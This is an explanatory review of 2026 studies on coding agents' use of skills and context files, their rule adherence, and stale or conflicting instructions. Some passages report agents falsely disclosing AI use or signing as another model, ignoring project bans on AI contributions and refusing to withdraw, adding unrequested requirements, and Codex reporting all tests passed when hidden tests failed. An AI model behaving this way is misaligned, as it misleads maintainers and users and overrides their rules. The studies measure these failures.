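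The agent decides which skills to open from their names and descriptions alone. *Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026), a plan for an experiment on this decision, gives the example of a task to make a web server read the headers of each request. The matching skill is named "Request header reading" and is described as for use when a server needs header values. Improving a skill's instructions won't help if its description doesn't lead the agent to open it. The agent is more likely to miss a skill when a job needs several. If it opens each relevant skill 60% of the time, independently, it will open all four that a job needs only about 13% of the time.

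Agents don't always open the skills they are given. In SkillsBench, Codex with GPT-5.5 opened at least one of the task's skills in 99% of runs, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 in 68%, and the weakest model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, in 46%. But opening skills more often might not have raised Claude Code's score much, since it passed 63.9% of the runs in which it opened a skill and 61.2% of all its runs.

### Large gains on specialist tasks

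SkillsBench has 87 tasks from eight fields, selected from 400 submissions. Each task comes with data files, a request written by a person, and a script that checks the result. The request never mentions the skills. Eighteen pairings of model and harness attempted every task three times with the skills available and three times without. The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every pairing improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

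In one task, the agent has to analyse hedge funds' filings with the US securities regulator. The skill explains where to find the filings and how to compare them between quarters. With the skill, 68.5% of runs passed, and without it none did.

The researchers also ran candidate tasks with and without their skills before accepting them, and rejected those where they saw no difference. They picked skills from the top quarter on their own quality scale. The 16.6-point average therefore shows how much a good skill can help on a task that calls for one. A developer who installs a skill from a public marketplace will probably see a smaller gain.

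Part of the gain came from skills supplying requirements that the request had left out. Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, compared the requests, skills and checks, and found three tasks where the checks tested a requirement stated only in the skill. One task asks for the distance between an earthquake and a plate boundary, and the answer must be within 10 metres of a reference value. That value comes from a particular map projection, a way of flattening the globe, which is named in the skill but not in the request. The ordinary distance over the surface of a sphere is 3,553 km, which fails because the reference value is 3,878 km.

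Zhang and Long analysed runs that overlap with the published results. In those runs, leaving out the three tasks lowered the average gain from 17.6 to 15.3 points. Scores improved significantly on 30 of 83 tasks and fell significantly on none. But each condition had at most three runs, so a drop of less than about 24 points on a single task would usually go undetected.

### Skills that agents write for themselves

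Li and colleagues also tested whether agents could write their own skills, using two sessions per task. In the first, an agent received the task and a skill from Anthropic on how to write skills, but not the expert-written skills. The researchers told it to write guides for this type of task and not to solve the task itself. In the second, a new agent attempted the task with only those guides and could not see the first agent's reasoning.

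| Pass rate | No skill | Self-written skills | Expert-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Skills written by experts raised the pass rate by 18.2 to 24.8 percentage points, while skills the models wrote for themselves lowered it by 8.1 to 11.5 points. Context files written by models had also done worse than those written by developers, but the gap was much smaller.

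Bad advice explains only part of this loss. In 10 of 12 runs that Li and colleagues examined closely, all with Codex or Gemini CLI, the second agent never mentioned the skills. An agent that ignores a skill should do about as well as one that has none, so it isn't clear why these two agents lost 11 points. With Claude Code, both sessions shared a single attempt, and on one task the attempt ended while the agent was still writing its skill, leaving nothing to grade.

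When the second agent used a guide, it could repeat the first agent's mistakes. In a task about the mass of a scanned object, the guide gave the measurements in millimetres, and both runs got the mass wrong by a factor of 1,000. The expert had warned against this assumption in their own skill. The researchers later changed the check to accept the millimetre reading too, so the request may have been ambiguous. In the clearest success, a self-written skill beat the expert's, but this result is misleading because the first agent had inspected the project and listed its faulty components and everything the checks would look for.

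### Little gain on everyday programming tasks

*SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from 98 public skills for software development, whereas SkillsBench starts from tasks. The researchers paired each skill with a real repository and had a language model write ten requests that call for the skill, with tests. Four pairings of agent and model handled all 980 requests once without the skill and once with its full text loaded. On average, programs passed 76.6% of their tests without the skill and 76.9% with it. In 69% of the comparisons, the skill didn't change the result.

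Of the 98 skills tested, four had a statistically detectable benefit, two did detectable harm, and 92 had no detectable effect. At the usual threshold, testing 98 skills that had no effect would produce about five false positives, so some of those six results may be due to chance. The two largest effects look more reliable because they went in the same direction in all four pairings. A skill about Viper, a library for reading a program's settings, raised the score by 17.7 points. All 40 runs with the skill used the library, compared with 20 of the 40 runs without the skill. In the other 20, the AI wrote its own code for reading settings, which often failed the tests. A skill about running Python tasks concurrently lowered the score by 17.0 points.

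A skill can do damage because it closely resembles the task. In one task, the model had to create four automation files in a folder called `ci/`. The skill contained a template for this kind of file, but its first line gave a different folder. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the template and passed 2 of 16 checks. Without the skill, it put the files in `ci/` and passed all 16.

Yang and Fan (2026), in *Signal or Noise?*, found that skills slightly reduced performance in web development. Their WebDev-Skills-Bench covers 31 public skills and 50 projects, each a chain of 20 tasks. The agent gets two attempts at each task, and a project ends when both fail. The researchers matched skills to projects by the libraries they use, which gave 117 pairs, and put the whole SKILL.md file in the prompt. They also ran the projects with an irrelevant skill of about the same length, to separate the effect of the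 content from that of the added length.

| | Change with matching skill | Change with irrelevant skill | Added token cost of matching skill | Pairs where matching skill helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −4.2 points | −3.3 points | 72% | 30% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | −2.3 points | −3.5 points | 91% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −2.0 points | −0.6 points | 394% | 36% |
| GPT-5.1 | −1.3 points | −0.2 points | 74% | 35% |

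For Sonnet and Qwen, an irrelevant skill did about as much harm as a matching one, which suggests that the length caused the harm. For GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek, most of the loss appeared only with the matching skill, so Yang and Fan attribute it to the skill's content. These differences are small, however, and Sonnet's average without any skill varied by 4.4 points across three repeats.

The added cost comes from choosing to keep the whole guide in every prompt. In SkillsBench, agents opened skills as they needed them. The average cost of a run rose from $5.21 to $6.74 for Claude Code with Opus 4.7, but fell slightly for Codex with GPT-5.5, from $3.08 to $2.99.

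The losses in web development were most consistent on easy tasks. One task asked for a pop-up form with the title "Create Blog". Sonnet gave the submit button the same text, and the test failed because it found the phrase twice. Without a skill, Sonnet renamed the button "Submit" on its second attempt and passed. With a skill that included a rule to name buttons after their action, it chose "Create Blog Post", which still contains the phrase. That attempt failed too, which ended the project. The rule is sensible, and a human user would have accepted either button, but following it kept Sonnet from making the simple change that would have passed the test.

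### Does specialist knowledge explain the difference?

The choice of tasks probably accounts for much of the disagreement, since SkillsBench kept only tasks where skills made a difference. It may also matter whether the task needs specialist knowledge that the model lacks, whether someone wrote the skill for that task, whether the skill includes working scripts, and whether the model receives it before or after writing its code. Of these four factors, researchers have directly varied only the fit between skill and task and, to a limited extent, the timing.

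Skills added 28.8 points in natural science, 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics. Without skills, agents passed 42.0% of the natural science tasks and 37.6% of the software engineering tasks, so the natural science tasks weren't harder. Their larger gain is what one would expect if skills supply specialist knowledge and models have learned less about laboratory and field methods than about programming. But the three tasks with undeclared requirements concern earthquakes, floods and proteins. If they all count as natural science, they account for about half of that field's gain.

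An agent may also lack a work habit rather than a fact. One testing skill in SWE-Skills-Bench raised the score of Codex with GPT-5.4 mini by 41 points. Without the skill, this agent installed the project's test tools for only four of the ten requests. With it, the agent installed them every time and ran the tests. The other three pairings of agent and model already did so for nine or ten requests, and the skill gave them no consistent benefit. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) cites an analysis by Jiang and colleagues in which skills served mainly to keep the agent to a procedure in 65.7% of cases, and to supply knowledge in only 4.5%.

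### Does the skill have to fit the task?

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, tested fit directly on the 23 SkillsBench tasks that have a single skill. They replaced it in turn with each of the five most relevant skills from a collection of 37,596 on public marketplaces. The last column averages their results for those five:

| Pass rate | No skill | Task's own skill | Marketplace skills |
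|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 36.2% | 49.3% | 40.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenClaw | 29.0% | 44.9% | 39.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B in OpenCode | 17.4% | 18.8% | 16.5% |

Relevant marketplace skills gave GPT-5.5 about a third of the gain it got from the task's own skill, and DeepSeek about two thirds. Qwen gained almost nothing from either. One task, for example, is to clean medical measurements whose units aren't labelled. The top-ranked marketplace skill converts medical units, but only when the user already knows the units, so the agent had to do the hard part, identifying them, by itself.

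The marketplace skills may also have been less well written, and these tasks were accepted into the benchmark partly because their own skills helped. Both would make fit seem to matter more than it does. Poor fit also can't explain the result of Han and colleagues, because their requests came from the skills. Those requests named the files to change and listed acceptance criteria, which left less for a skill to add.

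A skill also has to suggest a method that the agent can carry out. In an exam-scheduling task, the skills recommend integer programming, a demanding optimisation technique, although the request allows simpler ones. DeepSeek in Codex passed all three runs without the skills and ran out of time in all three with them. GPT-5.5 passed every run with the same skills, once by switching to a simpler method after its first failed. Three runs are a small sample, and in the larger set of runs that Zhang and Long analysed, agents timed out on this task about as often without the skills as with them.

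### Scripts, layout and timing

In the ten SkillsBench tasks with the largest gains, Li and colleagues noticed that some skills supplied a working script with tested settings instead of just describing the method. They didn't test those skills without the scripts. In the closest experiment, Yang and Fan took five pairs where the skill had helped and removed the example code from the skill's instructions. The model reads this code but doesn't run it. DeepSeek's score fell by 8.3 points, while Sonnet 4's rose by 15.3.

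*SkillJuror* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) changed only the layout of the skills for 82 tasks. It kept the scripts the same and put the same knowledge either in one long file or in a short one that points to supporting files. With the short file, agents opened an average of 3.85 of the skill's files instead of 1.18 and passed 17 more of 410 runs, a gain of about four percentage points. The benefit was weaker on tasks that depended on exact output formats or numerical thresholds.

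A skill might also do less harm if the model receives it after writing its code. *Grounded Skill Synthesis from Code at Scale for Agentic Intelligence* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes CodeSkillBank, a collection of about a million short skills that a language model extracted from 19,769 popular repositories. A model drafts a solution, a reviewer checks the draft using retrieved skills, and the model revises it. The comparison runs had the same review without skills. Across nine model settings and eight benchmarks, skills improved 57 of 72 results, left six unchanged and worsened nine.

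Only two of the eight benchmarks test coding in the narrow sense. The others cover mathematics, science and work in a terminal. On SWE-bench Verified, the collection of real problem reports, scores rose in all nine settings, by 0.4 to 20.2 points. On BigCodeBench, which has shorter coding problems, scores rose in six settings and fell in three.

These results show that skills can improve a review, but they don't show that a late skill works better than an early one. When Tong and colleagues put skills in the first prompt instead, they also removed the review, so the comparison doesn't isolate timing. They came closer when they trained a model on coding tasks. The model solved 24% of tasks without skills, 31–32% with skills in the prompt or in the grading of its practice attempts, and 38% when a reviewer used them on finished drafts. Some of that last gain may have come from the reviewer rather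 than the timing, and the researchers measured each version at a single point in training, without repeats.

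## Do coding agents follow the rules they are given?

A written rule changes an agent's work only if the agent reads it, follows it, and keeps following it throughout the session. Agents fall short on all three. Most rules researchers have tested concern how to work or how code should look rather than what it does, but a project's maintainers may still reject code that breaks them.

### Which documents agents open

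A coding agent receives its context file at launch but has to open most other documents itself. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (Gao and Chen, 2026) examined 557 sessions of real programming work. Agents read or searched documentation 1,615 times and wrote or edited it 1,401 times, but in 43% of the sessions they did neither.

Instruction files for agents, such as context files and skills, accounted for 34% of the readings and searches, and notes that agents had written, such as plans, accounted for 24%. Only 2% concerned API references, which describe a library's functions. Agents accessed a contributing guide, which tells newcomers to an open-source project how to submit changes, only once in all the sessions.

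Agents began 63% of these consultations on their own initiative and 10% after an error. When a test, build or tool failed, they first read code in 31% of cases and documentation in 5%. The transcripts don't show files loaded at launch or websites read in a browser, so agents see more instruction files, and perhaps more API references, than these counts include.

Pointing an agent to the rules doesn't ensure that it reads them. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) collected 823 rules from the documentation of 12 open-source projects and wrote an automatic check for each. One of Django's rules, for example, is to write a commit's subject line in the past tense and end it with a full stop. They tested four models, each in two harnesses, on 500 tasks. The prompt gave the web address of the project's rules and told the agent to look at them before starting.

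Agents tried to fetch the rules in 28.9% of runs and got at least some of the text in 12.6%. In one harness, GPT-5.6 Luna tried in 75.6% of its runs, compared with 2.8% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Many attempts failed for mundane reasons, such as a limit on how much output the harness passes to the model. When the researchers put the rules in a local file instead, agents opened it in 91.6% of runs.

### Following a rule by coincidence

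Although they had rarely seen the rules, the agents satisfied 57% of those that applied. Many rules ask for something the model would do anyway. The local file raised adherence by 8.75 points on average, and the gain depended heavily on the kind of rule, as the results from one of the two harnesses show:

| Adherence by kind of rule | Web address only | Rules in a local file |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 59.9% | 87.0% |
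| Pull requests and releases | 36.4% | 51.6% |
| Use of AI, such as disclosing it | 15.3% | 26.6% |
| Tests | 67.4% | 71.4% |
| Language and framework style | 84.0% | 85.1% |
| Documentation | 62.7% | 61.1% |

The style rules had little effect because the models already wrote conventional Python without them. The rules made a large difference to whether the models followed commit conventions, which vary by project (Django requires an issue number in the message, and Flask forbids one). They had almost no effect on correctness, with the share of tasks that passed the projects' tests falling by less than one percentage point in each harness.

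Huang, Que and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-IF*, tried to separate cases where a model follows a rule from cases where it would have done the same thing anyway. They ran coding tasks with a rule withheld to see what models did by default, and labelled rules that went against that default. Where they lacked such evidence, they relied on existing labels. Twelve models then worked on 60 tasks, each with 25 to 35 rules spread over the prompt, the context file and other places. Claude Opus 4.7 followed the most rules (85.9%) and StepFun 3.5 the fewest (72.1%).

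Every model scored lower on rules that went against its defaults than it did overall, by 3.6 to 7.4 points. Those rules make up about half of the overall score, so the gap between them and the remaining rules is larger, about 12 points on average. The exact scores are uncertain because a language model took part in 87% of the verdicts, and in an earlier check such verdicts matched a human's only 69% of the time.

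### From a written rule to a checking script

To study rules in ordinary use, Voria and colleagues matched 621 versions of context files with 6,541 commits that Copilot, Claude Code or Codex had made in 268 repositories while those versions were in effect. A language model extracted 14,902 candidate instructions from the files. Fewer than half, 6,552, explicitly told the agent to do something specific that would leave a trace in the commit. An instruction to run a style checker doesn't qualify, because the commit doesn't show whether the agent ran it.

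The researchers turned these instructions into scripts as follows:

1. A language model describes what a commit that follows the rule looks like. If method names must be in camelCase, every method name that the commit adds or changes has to fit that pattern.
2. A code generator writes ten scripts that check for this. Separately, it writes ten pairs of invented commits, in which one commit follows the rule and the other breaks it.
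3. Every script runs on every pair. The researchers accept the best script if it judges at least two pairs correctly and another script gets at least 60% of the same pairs right.
4. The accepted script runs on real commits, but only those that touch the same types of file as the invented ones. A rule about Python names skips a commit that changes only a settings file.

Without the restriction to relevant files, the results would have looked much too good, because 62% of the accepted scripts report success when they find nothing to check. The restriction still lets through some irrelevant commits, since a commit that touches any Python file counts as relevant to a rule about Python files, even if the rule concerns a different part of the project.

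This process produced scripts for 4,123 instructions, 2,053 of which had at least one relevant commit. Agents followed the average instruction in 59.8% of its relevant commits, but they followed 54.4% of these instructions every time, 37.3% never, and only 8.3% some of the time.

Part of this split comes from small samples. Half of the instructions had three relevant commits or fewer, and a quarter had just one, so adherence for that quarter could only be 0% or 100%. But 86% of instructions with at least five relevant commits were still at one extreme or the other.

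Faulty scripts could also produce such a split, because a script that implements a rule incorrectly tends to give the same wrong result for every commit. One of the researchers reviewed 94 accepted scripts and found that only 67 implemented their rule correctly. The most common mistake was to treat an example in the context file as a requirement, which makes a script too strict. Some of the rules that agents seemed never to follow may therefore have faulty scripts. The scripts also check whole files rather than only the changed lines, so an agent can be faulted for a violation that was already there.

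Adherence varied with the subject of the rule. It averaged 63.6% for implementation details, such as naming, and 49.2% for testing, a difference that held when the researchers required more commits per instruction. Adherence to rules about the development process, such as how to manage branches, averaged 34.0%, but the researchers could check only 50 of these rules, and the gap didn't hold in the stricter analysis.

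Copilot followed 66.0% of its instructions on average, Claude Code 52.2% and Codex 51.2%, and Copilot's lead over Claude Code held up. However, the comparison didn't adjust for the kinds of rules, projects and languages each agent worked with, so it doesn't establish that Copilot is better at following instructions. The study also doesn't show what the agents would have done without the instruction files.

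### One trivial rule in 1,650 sessions

Researchers can be sure that a rule causes a behaviour if they pick something no agent would do by itself. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) told Claude Code to begin the body of every new or changed function with the comment `// @tracked`. Without the rule, Claude Code added the comment to none of 1,669 functions. The rule is also simple and would be hard for an agent to misunderstand.

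McMillan ran 1,650 sessions, most of them with Claude Sonnet 4.6, on five tasks in two TypeScript web projects. He varied the length of the context file, the position of the rule, and the number of files. In some sessions, a second file contradicted the rule with an instruction to keep such comments out of function bodies.

| What varied | Share of functions with the comment |
|---|---|
| Length of the file | 60.0% (25 lines), 65.2% (100), 67.7% (250), 64.0% (500) |
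| Position of the rule, from top to bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of files | 67.7% (one), 68.2% (two), 61.7% (four) |
| Contradicting rule | 63.7% (absent), 64.1% (present) |

None of these differences was statistically significant. For length and contradiction, the data were about 10 and 19 times more likely if there was little or no effect than if there was a larger one. For position and the number of files, the experiment could have missed an effect of up to about six points. There was no sign of the agent overlooking rules in the middle of the file, a problem one might expect from older research on long prompts, though 500 lines is short by the standards of that research.

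The agent left out the comment in about a third of functions, whatever the file looked like. Even in the 112 sessions where it explicitly acknowledged the rule, the agent broke it in 28% of the functions it wrote.

How often the agent followed the rule depended far more on the task than on the file. It marked 71.3% of functions when it built an analytics dashboard, but only 45.1% when it reorganised an existing sidebar. The sidebar task was the only one that mainly changed existing code, but the two tasks also differ in many other ways. This one comparison therefore doesn't show that agents forget rules when they edit, and McMillan doesn't claim that it does.

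McMillan detected no relationship between following this rule and the quality of the code after accounting for the task. This is unsurprising, because the comment the rule requires does nothing.

### Adherence later in a session

McMillan also found that the odds of the agent following the rule fell by about 5.6% with each additional function it wrote (odds ratio 0.944). These odds are the chance that the agent follows the rule divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 5.6% fall in the odds is not a fall of 5.6 percentage points in the chance of following the rule.

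Suppose the agent has an 80% chance of adding the comment to one function. The odds are 80 to 20, or 4. For the next function, they are 4 × 0.944 = 3.78, which is a chance of 3.78 ÷ 4.78 = 79.1%. The loss is less than one point, but it adds up:

| Further functions | Odds | Chance of following the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 80% |
| 1 | 3.78 | 79% |
| 10 | 2.25 | 69% |
| 20 | 1.26 | 56% |

The real decline was less steady than this. In about two thirds of the sessions with Sonnet on the main project, the agent missed at least one function, and half of those sessions had their first miss by the fourth function. After the first miss, the agent still followed the rule 55% of the time. When the task was to add a login system, adherence dropped and then recovered, so there was no overall trend. On the dashboard, the odds of following the rule fell by 17% with each function.

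Adherence also depended on the type of code. In the dashboard's component files, which hold the building blocks of a page, the agent marked 98% of the first three functions it wrote in a session, 66% of functions 4 to 15, and 14% of functions 16 to 23. In files for whole pages and layouts, adherence stayed high throughout. A single rate of decline therefore doesn't describe any of the tasks very well.

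McMillan noticed the decline while analysing the data, not by testing for it, so it needs confirmation from a new experiment. It also appeared in the second project and with Claude Opus 4.6. Each session was a single request, so the results may not apply to long conversations, where the agent may lose the rules when it summarises earlier messages, or may load them again.

### How many rules, and in what words?

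McMillan's longer files surrounded one rule with more text, but he checked only that rule. An agent that has to satisfy many rules at once faces a harder problem, even if it rarely breaks any one of them. If it follows each of n rules with probability p, independently of the others, then

chance of following all of them = pⁿ

An agent that follows each rule 95% of the time will follow every rule in 60% of cases when there are ten rules, but in fewer than 2% when there are 80.

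Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave five models between 10 and 160 rules for a piece of writing, such as words to use or avoid and the number of paragraphs. By 80 rules, no response from any model satisfied them all. This held whether the rules were in a list, a table or prose, and whether they came in the system prompt or the user's message. The models could still have followed most of the individual rules, since one broken rule was enough to fail a response.

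Other evidence suggests that models can also become less likely to follow each individual rule as more are added. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026) tested seven models, most of them small, on rules for replacing one word with another. The estimated number of rules at which the probability of correct execution fell to 50% ranged from 10 for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning to about 36 for GPT-4o mini. The larger models that Huang and colleagues tested followed 72–86% of their rules when 25 to 35 applied, but that study didn't vary the number, so it can't show whether fewer rules would have helped. Neither study establishes a safe maximum for a context file, where most rules apply to only some of the work.

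Fewer studies have tested how the wording of rules affects compliance. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) added a policy to context files and varied the style in which it was written. The policy applied to every change the agent made and could be checked mechanically. How often agents complied depended on the style. McMillan tested the layout of files but kept the wording fixed, so his results don't show whether the phrasing of rules matters.

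In Huang and colleagues' experiment, models followed 90.6% of rules that stated a preference but only 76.0% of rules that required or forbade something. The two groups contained different rules, not the same rules worded differently, and the researchers suggest that the preferences more often matched what models do anyway. The result therefore doesn't mean that people should phrase rules as preferences.

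Voria and colleagues advise writing one concrete behaviour per rule and leaving out qualifiers such as "when appropriate". This is sensible, particularly as almost a third of the statements in the context files they studied weren't explicit instructions. But they measured adherence only for explicit, specific rules, so they didn't test whether agents follow these more often than vague ones.

### Rules that ask an agent to stop

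Some open-source projects now have rules about the use of AI. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, built a benchmark called RepoComplianceBench from 106 reported problems in 49 such projects. Each problem tests one of four kinds of rule: a ban on AI contributions, or a requirement to disclose AI use, to run certain checks, or to leave a step to a human. Four agents had to fix each problem, commit the change and describe it in a pull request.

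The agents had four levels of help. In the first, they simply worked in the repository. In the others, the context file reminded them that the project had an AI policy, or quoted the relevant rule, or the researchers told an agent that had broken the rule which clause it had violated and asked it to fix its submission. Without help, agents opened the relevant policy file in 12 of 347 runs (3.5%), leaving aside cases where it loaded automatically. These are the results for the two rules that ask for extra work:

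| Adherence | Disclose AI: no help | Rule quoted | After feedback | Run checks: no help | Rule quoted | After feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23% | 20% | 81% | 54% | 46% | 97% |
| Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex | 17% | 60% | 55% | 4% | 8% | 100% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 40% | 76% | 96% | 92% | 92% | 100% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 77% | 97% | 42% | 42% | 90% |

Quoting the rule made three of the four agents disclose much more often, but none ran noticeably more checks. According to the paper's summary, reminders, quotations and feedback all raised adherence to 77–100%, but for the checks only feedback did so. GPT-5.3-Codex ran the checks in 4% of its runs without help and in every run after a single message, which suggests it had been able to run them all along.

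Some disclosures were false. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek sometimes signed their work as Claude, which the researchers counted as a violation. Some agents also ticked a box in the pull request saying no AI was involved. A harness could prevent the false signatures by filling in the model's name automatically.

No agent obeyed a ban on AI contributions without help. When the context file quoted the ban, GPT-5.5 declined to contribute in 3 of 30 runs and the others never did. After the researchers pointed to the ban and asked the agents to withdraw their contributions, Claude Code complied in 7 of 30 runs, DeepSeek in 4 of 27, GPT-5.3-Codex in 2 of 30 and GPT-5.5 in none. No agent left human-only steps to a human without help either, but that result is rough, with only nine or ten runs each.

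Yang and colleagues conclude that agents accept instructions to extend their work but resist instructions to undo it, and that more capable models resist more. The data fit the first claim well, but the second rests mainly on the difference between zero and two withdrawals in 30 runs, which could easily be chance. The agents may have put the user's request above the project's policy, since a ban conflicts with the request to fix the problem, whereas a disclosure or a check can be added to the finished work. Whatever the reason, a project can't count on a written ban to keep AI contributions out, and the researchers recommend enforcing it outside the agent, for instance with a check that blocks the merge.

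## What happens when a document is out of date or conflicts with the task or its tests?

An agent that follows written instructions will sometimes follow wrong ones. Often the instructions were once right, but someone changed the code without updating them. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, cite a survey of 441 company repositories where nobody had changed 73.8% of the AI configuration files since adding them. Some of those files may still be accurate, but in another survey they cite, an automatic checker flagged 23.0% of 356 public repositories for instruction files that seemed to mention deleted or renamed code. Even OpenAI's Codex repository had, for 24 days, an AGENTS.md file with an instruction to update a deleted document.

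### Paths that no longer exist

Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, took three outdated lines from the instruction files of active open-source projects and measured how each affected an agent's work. Each line named a file or folder that had since moved:

- **A test command.** In pyflow, a tool for analysing Python programs, the command for running one group of tests pointed to their old folder.
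- **A procedure.** In aghub, a project written in Rust, the steps for adding a component placed the new code in an old folder.
- **A code location.** In cog, a tool for packaging machine-learning models, the line gave the old location of a central file.

The maintainers had edited these instruction files 2, 4 and 13 times since the moves without correcting the lines.

The researchers planted 22 small bugs in the three projects and had Claude Code fix them, running either Claude Haiku 5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5.5. They left the line as it was, corrected it or removed it, and repeated each combination five to seven times, for 732 runs in total. They then counted the runs in which the agent used the old path:

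| Runs that used the old path | Line left stale | Line corrected | Line removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Procedure | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Code location | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

Agents used an outdated line of documentation when the task led them to it. Every pyflow fix ends with running the tests, so agents used the outdated test command in nearly every run. In aghub, agents went to the old folder in 39 of 40 runs when the bug report named only the general area of the problem, and in 16 of 40 when it named the faulty function. None of the cog tasks required the file that had moved, so the cog result doesn't show that agents ignore outdated locations.

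The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run with either version of the line. The clearest effect of the stale version was extra tool calls in pyflow, where Sonnet made 7.8 per task with the stale command and 5.8 with the corrected one. That difference is tentative because it isn't statistically significant after adjusting for the number of comparisons. Haiku's runs varied too much to show any difference.

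More worryingly, the stale command could make an untested fix look tested, which a pass rate doesn't show. The command ran no tests because the folder was gone, and it ended with an error. But the agents had passed its output through a second program to shorten it, and the shell reported that program's success instead. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the stale command, the first check of the finished fix tested nothing. Sonnet went on to run real tests every time, but an agent that trusted the reported success would have stopped there.

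Agents recovered in 130 of the 133 runs that used an old path, typically within two more tool calls and mostly by searching the repository. They mentioned the outdated line in only 21 of their final messages and never suggested correcting it. No agent edited an instruction file in any of the 732 runs. Leaving the file alone was reasonable because the request was only to fix a bug, but the next session will encounter the same outdated line.

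Correcting the line worked better than deleting it. Without a test command, Sonnet again needed 7.8 calls per task in pyflow because it had to work out how to run the tests. In aghub, agents sometimes guessed the old folder from the structure of the code. These results cover only three lines and two models from one company, but they suggest that a correct test command can save an agent some work even when it doesn't change the outcome.

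### Conventions that the code has abandoned

An outdated coding convention may produce no error, whereas a missing folder produces one that gives the agent a reason to look elsewhere. Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file required one convention and the existing code used another. For example, the file might require `print` for status messages while every module used Python's logging system. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol added a feature to each project, making four or five such choices per feature.

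Agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices and the code in 4.2%. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 final messages but usually followed the file anyway. Codex rarely mentioned the conflict, and in 20 of 80 runs it rewrote existing code to match the file. The researchers restored the projects' original tests after those 20 runs, and the tests failed in 17 of them.

A wrong rule can be worse than no rule. Mehtiyev and colleagues describe an experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues in which agents chose the better of two implementations 100% of the time when a written standard called for it, 33% of the time when there was no standard, and never when the standard called for the worse one.

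Xu and Wu largely reversed the agents' choices with one sentence in the user's personal instruction file. The sentence told agents to follow the existing code when it disagreed with the documentation, and to report each inconsistency. Agents then followed the code in 91.4% of their choices and stopped rewriting it, and the tests passed in all 160 runs.

The researchers think agents follow stale files because the model receives the file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output, so that malicious text on a web page can't take control of an agent. This explanation is plausible, but the success of the added sentence is weak evidence for it, since an explicit order to prefer the code might work whatever the cause. A stronger test would be to deliver the same outdated rule as tool output and check whether agents still follow it.

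The sentence also works only if the file is the outdated source, as it was in all 40 projects. A team moving from `print` to logging may write the new rule before changing the old code, and agents given this sentence would then keep writing `print`. Asking agents to report inconsistencies is useful in either case, because someone who knows the project can decide which source is right.

### A rule that clashed with the task

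McMillan detected no effect from a second file that contradicted a rule, but the rule concerned only a comment in the code. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, found that a conflict can greatly reduce correctness when it affects what the program does. He tested a 278-word rules file adapted from the one that reduced defects in his single-turn study. Four coding agents worked on small web services for payments, insurance claims, scheduling and access control. Claude Code was tested on 20 services and each of the other three agents on 12 or 13.

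Each service came with a three-step task and between 5 and 12 hidden tests, which Dhuri had written from the task descriptions before any run. Agents worked with no file, with the rules file, or with a neutral file of about the same length that contained no checkable rules. The table gives the average share of hidden tests passed after the last step:

| Hidden tests passed | No file | Rules file | Neutral file |
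|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 98.5% | 97.2% | 95.0% |
| Codex | 99.0% | 67.7% | 100.0% |
| Gemini CLI | 96.0% | 97.8% | 96.4% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek | 99.1% | 96.7% | 97.9% |

Codex scored 31 points lower with the rules file, while the other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points. File length can't explain the drop, because Codex passed every test with the neutral file.

The cause was a rule about idempotency. An operation is idempotent if performing it twice has the same effect as performing it once. Marking an invoice as paid is idempotent, but charging a customer's card isn't. The difference matters when a network loses the reply to a request, because the program that sent the request may send it again. To prevent a second charge, the sender can attach an idempotency key, a label unique to the request. If the service has already handled a request with that key, it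 doesn't charge the card again.

The rules file required such a key for any operation that a caller might retry, and gave payment calls as an example. But it also told the agent to implement exactly what each task specified, and the task descriptions didn't mention keys. The file also told agents to choose the strictest reading of an ambiguous requirement, but not to "invent scope".

Codex applied the idempotency rule to parts of the services where the task hadn't asked for it. In one access-control task, it had to add a way to issue credentials to other programs, and it made the service require an idempotency key with each request for credentials. The hidden tests sent no keys, so only one of the three tests for that step passed. Codex's own tests matched its reading of the rule, and it reported that all 17 tests passed.

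In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, Codex reported that the task was complete and all tests passed, but fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. Codex's score fell on 6 of its 12 services, and its messages mentioned the added requirement in all six.

Whether Codex made a mistake depends on which instruction should have taken priority. Dhuri's tests match the task, but he acknowledges that the file's wording makes Codex's reading defensible. A team that wanted a key on every operation that can be retried would have preferred Codex's code to the others', but would still have had to tell everyone who uses the service about the new requirement.

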